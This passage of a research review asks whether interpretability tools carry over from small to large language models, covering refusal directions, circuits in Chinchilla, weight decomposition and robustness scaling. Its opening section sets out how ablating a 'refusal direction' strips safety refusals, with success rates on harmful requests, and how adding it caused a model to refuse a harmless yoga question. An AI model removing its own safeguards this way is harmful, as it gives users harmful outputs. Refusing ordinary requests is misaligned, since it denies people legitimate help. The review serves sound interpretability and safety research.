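r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the version of r that worked best on other instructions. To suppress refusal, they removed the part of every activation x that lies along r:

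x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. To cause refusal, they added r to the activations at one layer. Both changes worked across the 13 models. With r added, one Gemma model declined to list three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing r did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 79.9% before. How well it unlocked harmful answers depended on the model family and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The table gives the percentage of 159 harmful requests for which the altered model produced the harmful behavior:

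| Model | With default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Size made little difference in Qwen. In Llama 2, the method worked less well on the two larger models, especially with the system prompt.

The finding that one direction is enough to control refusal held up, but later papers found that it isn't the only such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and mixtures of them control it too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost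 perpendicular, yet steering with any of them had much the same effect. The extra directions appeared in every model tested, so model size didn't cause the earlier overstatement that refusal has a single direction. Arditi and colleagues had called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not extend to larger proprietary models.

### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

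A circuit is harder to transfer than a direction because the explanation has to cover several components and what passes between them. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a model about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 in which earlier researchers had traced a well-known circuit. They studied how Chinchilla gives the letter of the correct answer to an MMLU question. They needed a large model for this because the 7-billion-parameter version was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options, while the 70-billion version was right 68% of the time.

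Just 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components (5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter's score in multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced those 45 components' activations with the ones from another question that had a different correct letter. Chinchilla then mostly chose the second question's letter. So the existing tools for locating a circuit transferred, at least on the six MMLU topics chosen because Chinchilla did well on them.

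The explanation of what the circuit does held up only partly. Some heads attend to the correct answer's label and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads look for "the Nth item in a list", and they compressed the information the heads use for this into three dimensions without hurting performance on normal questions. Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons made no significant difference. If the guess were right, changing the labels shouldn't matter either, but when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

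This may not be a failure of scale either, because circuits in small models might fail the same test. Earlier circuit studies usually identified the important components but did not work out what information passed between them well enough to predict behavior on unusual prompts.

### Splitting up weights

Parameter decomposition is still making the passage from toy models to large ones. The 2025 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), recovered the known mechanisms in all of their toy networks. SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

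W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Piece c measures the input along direction v_c and writes the result along direction u_c. Small helper networks estimate how necessary each piece is for a given input. SPD then shrinks the unnecessary pieces by random amounts, and training penalizes any change this makes to the output. A second penalty favors rating fewer pieces as necessary.

Random shrinking can miss a bad decomposition. Suppose SPD rates 100 pieces as unnecessary, but 50 of them each add 1 to an output and the other 50 each subtract 1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, and shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the output by only about 3, but removing just the 50 negative pieces changes it by 50.

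Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the most damaging combination during training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), follows the same logic as an adaptive attack on a defense. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had earlier used SPD to recover the two-step induction circuit in a toy model and to find pieces for "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small. VPD decomposed a whole language model, though one with only four layers and 67 million parameters. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as the latents of transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder, and less often split one concept into several near-copies. The VPD researchers used what they had learned about the pieces to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

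VPD did badly when other researchers tried it on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model judge four texts that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing. Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations, scored 0.62 and also produced interpretable pieces for a matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

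The developers of the rival method made the comparison, which covers single matrices. Their method also drops VPD's requirement that the unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects in their tests. By late 2026, the strict version had worked on one whole small model, and a looser version had worked on single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

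### What predicts whether a tool carries over

The difference in size between two models is almost useless for predicting whether the refusal direction will transfer between them. Armstrong and colleagues transferred it between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Because the models' activation vectors differ in length, the researchers first ran both models in each pair on the same unlabeled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

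With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the imported direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%, while random directions had at most 1%. With those prompts included, a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter model with 101% of the effect of that model's own direction, and transfer from the larger model to the smaller one reached 96%.

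What mattered was whether the prompts used to fit the map covered the part of activation space that the tool relies on. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

δ is the tool's direction in the source model. S keeps the parts of δ along axes where the prompts' activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. If the total squared variation along an axis is s, S multiplies that part of δ by s/(s + λ), where λ is a constant from the fitting procedure. For example, a direction might have parts 0.6 and 0.8 along two axes. If s is 99 along the first and 0 along the second, and λ is 1, S changes the parts to 0.594 and 0, so c is about 0.59. The score needs no labels and tracked transfer success in more than 16,000 runs.

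The text used to fit a map can match a tool's topic but still cover its inputs poorly. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a set of science questions, but the map recovered only 16% of the gain from a tool for picking correct ARC answers. That tool's input is a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was fitted only on questions.

These averages leave out models in which the native tool doesn't work. Mistral-7B, for example, refused only 9% of harmful prompts before any intervention, so it doesn't count as a target for refusal. The study therefore shows that a working tool can transfer between models, but not that every model has one. It still supports part of the case made in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), which predicts that an intervention found in a 1-billion-parameter model will steer the same concepts in a 70-billion-parameter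 one. That position paper goes too far in citing the toy model of superposition as evidence that feature directions stay stable across sizes. *Toy Models of Superposition* expresses much less confidence that the toy model's geometry carries over.

For circuits, the design of the attention heads may matter more than model size. In older transformers, each head has its own keys and values, the numbers that help determine where it attends and what it copies. In many newer ones, groups of heads share them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) traced three circuits in models of six sizes, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Circuits took up one or two heads in the models with shared keys and values, and tens to hundreds in the others. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) seems to conflict with this result. Intervening on the most influential head changed up to 43–63% of answers in the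 older design and only 20% in the newer one, where the effect should be larger if circuits are concentrated in so few heads. The studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflict. Either way, circuits found in the older design may not reliably predict those in the newer one.

A small model's circuit can still be a useful starting point. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict those in larger ones, across two model families and six tasks. The predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behavior well, and occasionally did so better than circuits found directly in that model. They did worse for harder pairs of models.

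### Trends over many sizes

A comparison of only two model sizes can show almost any trend. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models, with up to 14 billion, to classify texts. They then attacked the models by adding a few tokens to the end of each text. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than the one with 124 million. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, size made no clear difference.

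Other trends were smoother. More computation steadily improved the attacks at every model size. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every size studied, though by less in larger models. Extrapolating from only the smallest models may therefore understate the defender's prospects.

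### How often do changes to transformers carry over?

Nobody has counted how many interpretability methods fail on larger models. The closest count is of attempts to improve the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt published modifications in one codebase and trained 51 variants with the same settings. Fifteen reached a lower final loss than the ordinary transformer, some by a tiny margin. Five of the 15 were versions of the gated neurons that Llama and Qwen now use. Most of the others were also minor changes, used more parameters, ran more slowly, or had been developed in the same codebase.

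Errors in reimplementing the methods probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. But every model roughly matched a 223-million-parameter transformer in either size or amount of computation, so the study tests transfer between codebases and tasks, not to larger models.

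Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, did vary the size. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced, is a good example. The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with the number of parameters in brackets:

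| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 (16M) | 57.1 (19M) |
| Small | 65.3 (60M) | 66.2 (79M) |
| Base | 74.0 (223M) | 70.5 (218M) |
| Large | 78.3 (738M) | 77.1 (1.0B) |
| XL | 81.5 (2.9B) | 78.3 (2.2B) |

The Evolved Transformer's early lead is slight, and it had more parameters at those sizes. The "large" row is better evidence that its advantage disappeared, because it performed worse there despite being bigger.

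Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance, then corrected for the number of comparisons. Two modifications were clearly better than the baseline, five were clearly worse, and 12 were not clearly different. One of the two better modifications then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

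The direction of an effect carried over to larger models much better than its magnitude. Nine modifications finished training at 3 billion parameters. The seven that had scored above the baseline in the smaller models did so again, and the two that had scored well below it remained well below it. But the ranking of the seven in the smaller models did not predict their ranking in the larger ones. Measuring only the loss would also have missed the damage from one modification, which raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 tests by 16 percentage points.

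These failure rates don't apply directly to interpretability, because a modification has to beat a strong, well-tuned design to count as a success, while a claim about a network's mechanism only has to be true. But the same method of counting failures could be used for interpretability. Zhao and colleagues chose modifications that already had published gains, ran them all under the same conditions and reported the ones that did nothing. The interpretability record lacks such reports of null results.

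### What do the failures mean?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott cite disappointments with feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT illusion, the Chinchilla circuit and sparse autoencoders as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer networks at all. Separately, they argue that because a large model's weights can take up terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out exceptions, and the dangers often lie in those exceptions. Chinchilla's trouble with unusual labels fits this argument well.

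Hendrycks and Hiscott list only failures, so their list is biased as a survey of the record. They treat the Chinchilla study mainly as a warning, though the tools for finding the circuit worked, and they describe the circuit as a group of neurons when most of its components were attention heads. They prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop that looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, but they don't search for its failures in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues cite one such failure, in which directions transferred between model families often changed behavior no more than random directions did.

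But the success of the refusal direction doesn't clearly count against them. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing average activations, without tracing the circuit that produces it, so it's at least as much a success for representation engineering as for reverse-engineering.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame researchers for trusting appealing pictures and seldom stating a hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong. They compare this to applying low-dimensional intuitions in high dimensions. Most values of a one-dimensional bell curve lie near its center, but in 1,000 dimensions almost all the points lie in a thin shell about 32 standard deviations from the center. They also note that few researchers checked whether explanations helped anyone. In one study they cite, saliency maps didn't improve people's predictions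 of a network's answers, and in another they helped only a little.

Their two case studies, saliency maps and single neurons, were already known for misleading results, so they can't show how common the problem is. The diagnosis fits Guided Backprop, whose flaws a simple test with random weights could have exposed years earlier. It fits influence functions poorly, because Koh and Liang made precise predictions and checked them by retraining, and the method still did badly on deeper networks. Practice has also improved since 2020. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that methods based on interventions now often make weakly to moderately falsifiable claims. The "Nth item in a list" hypothesis was one such claim, and the experiment with random letters showed it was incomplete.

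Sharkey and colleagues treat such failures as open problems that better methods may solve. Many of them develop the methods in question at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they have reason to expect progress. Their view is also hard to refute, because any failure can be counted as another open problem. Parameter decomposition, which Sharkey helped develop partly to overcome the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, allows a fairer test. Its supporters could state in advance what size of model it should handle, by what date, and how well its components should score against a randomized baseline.
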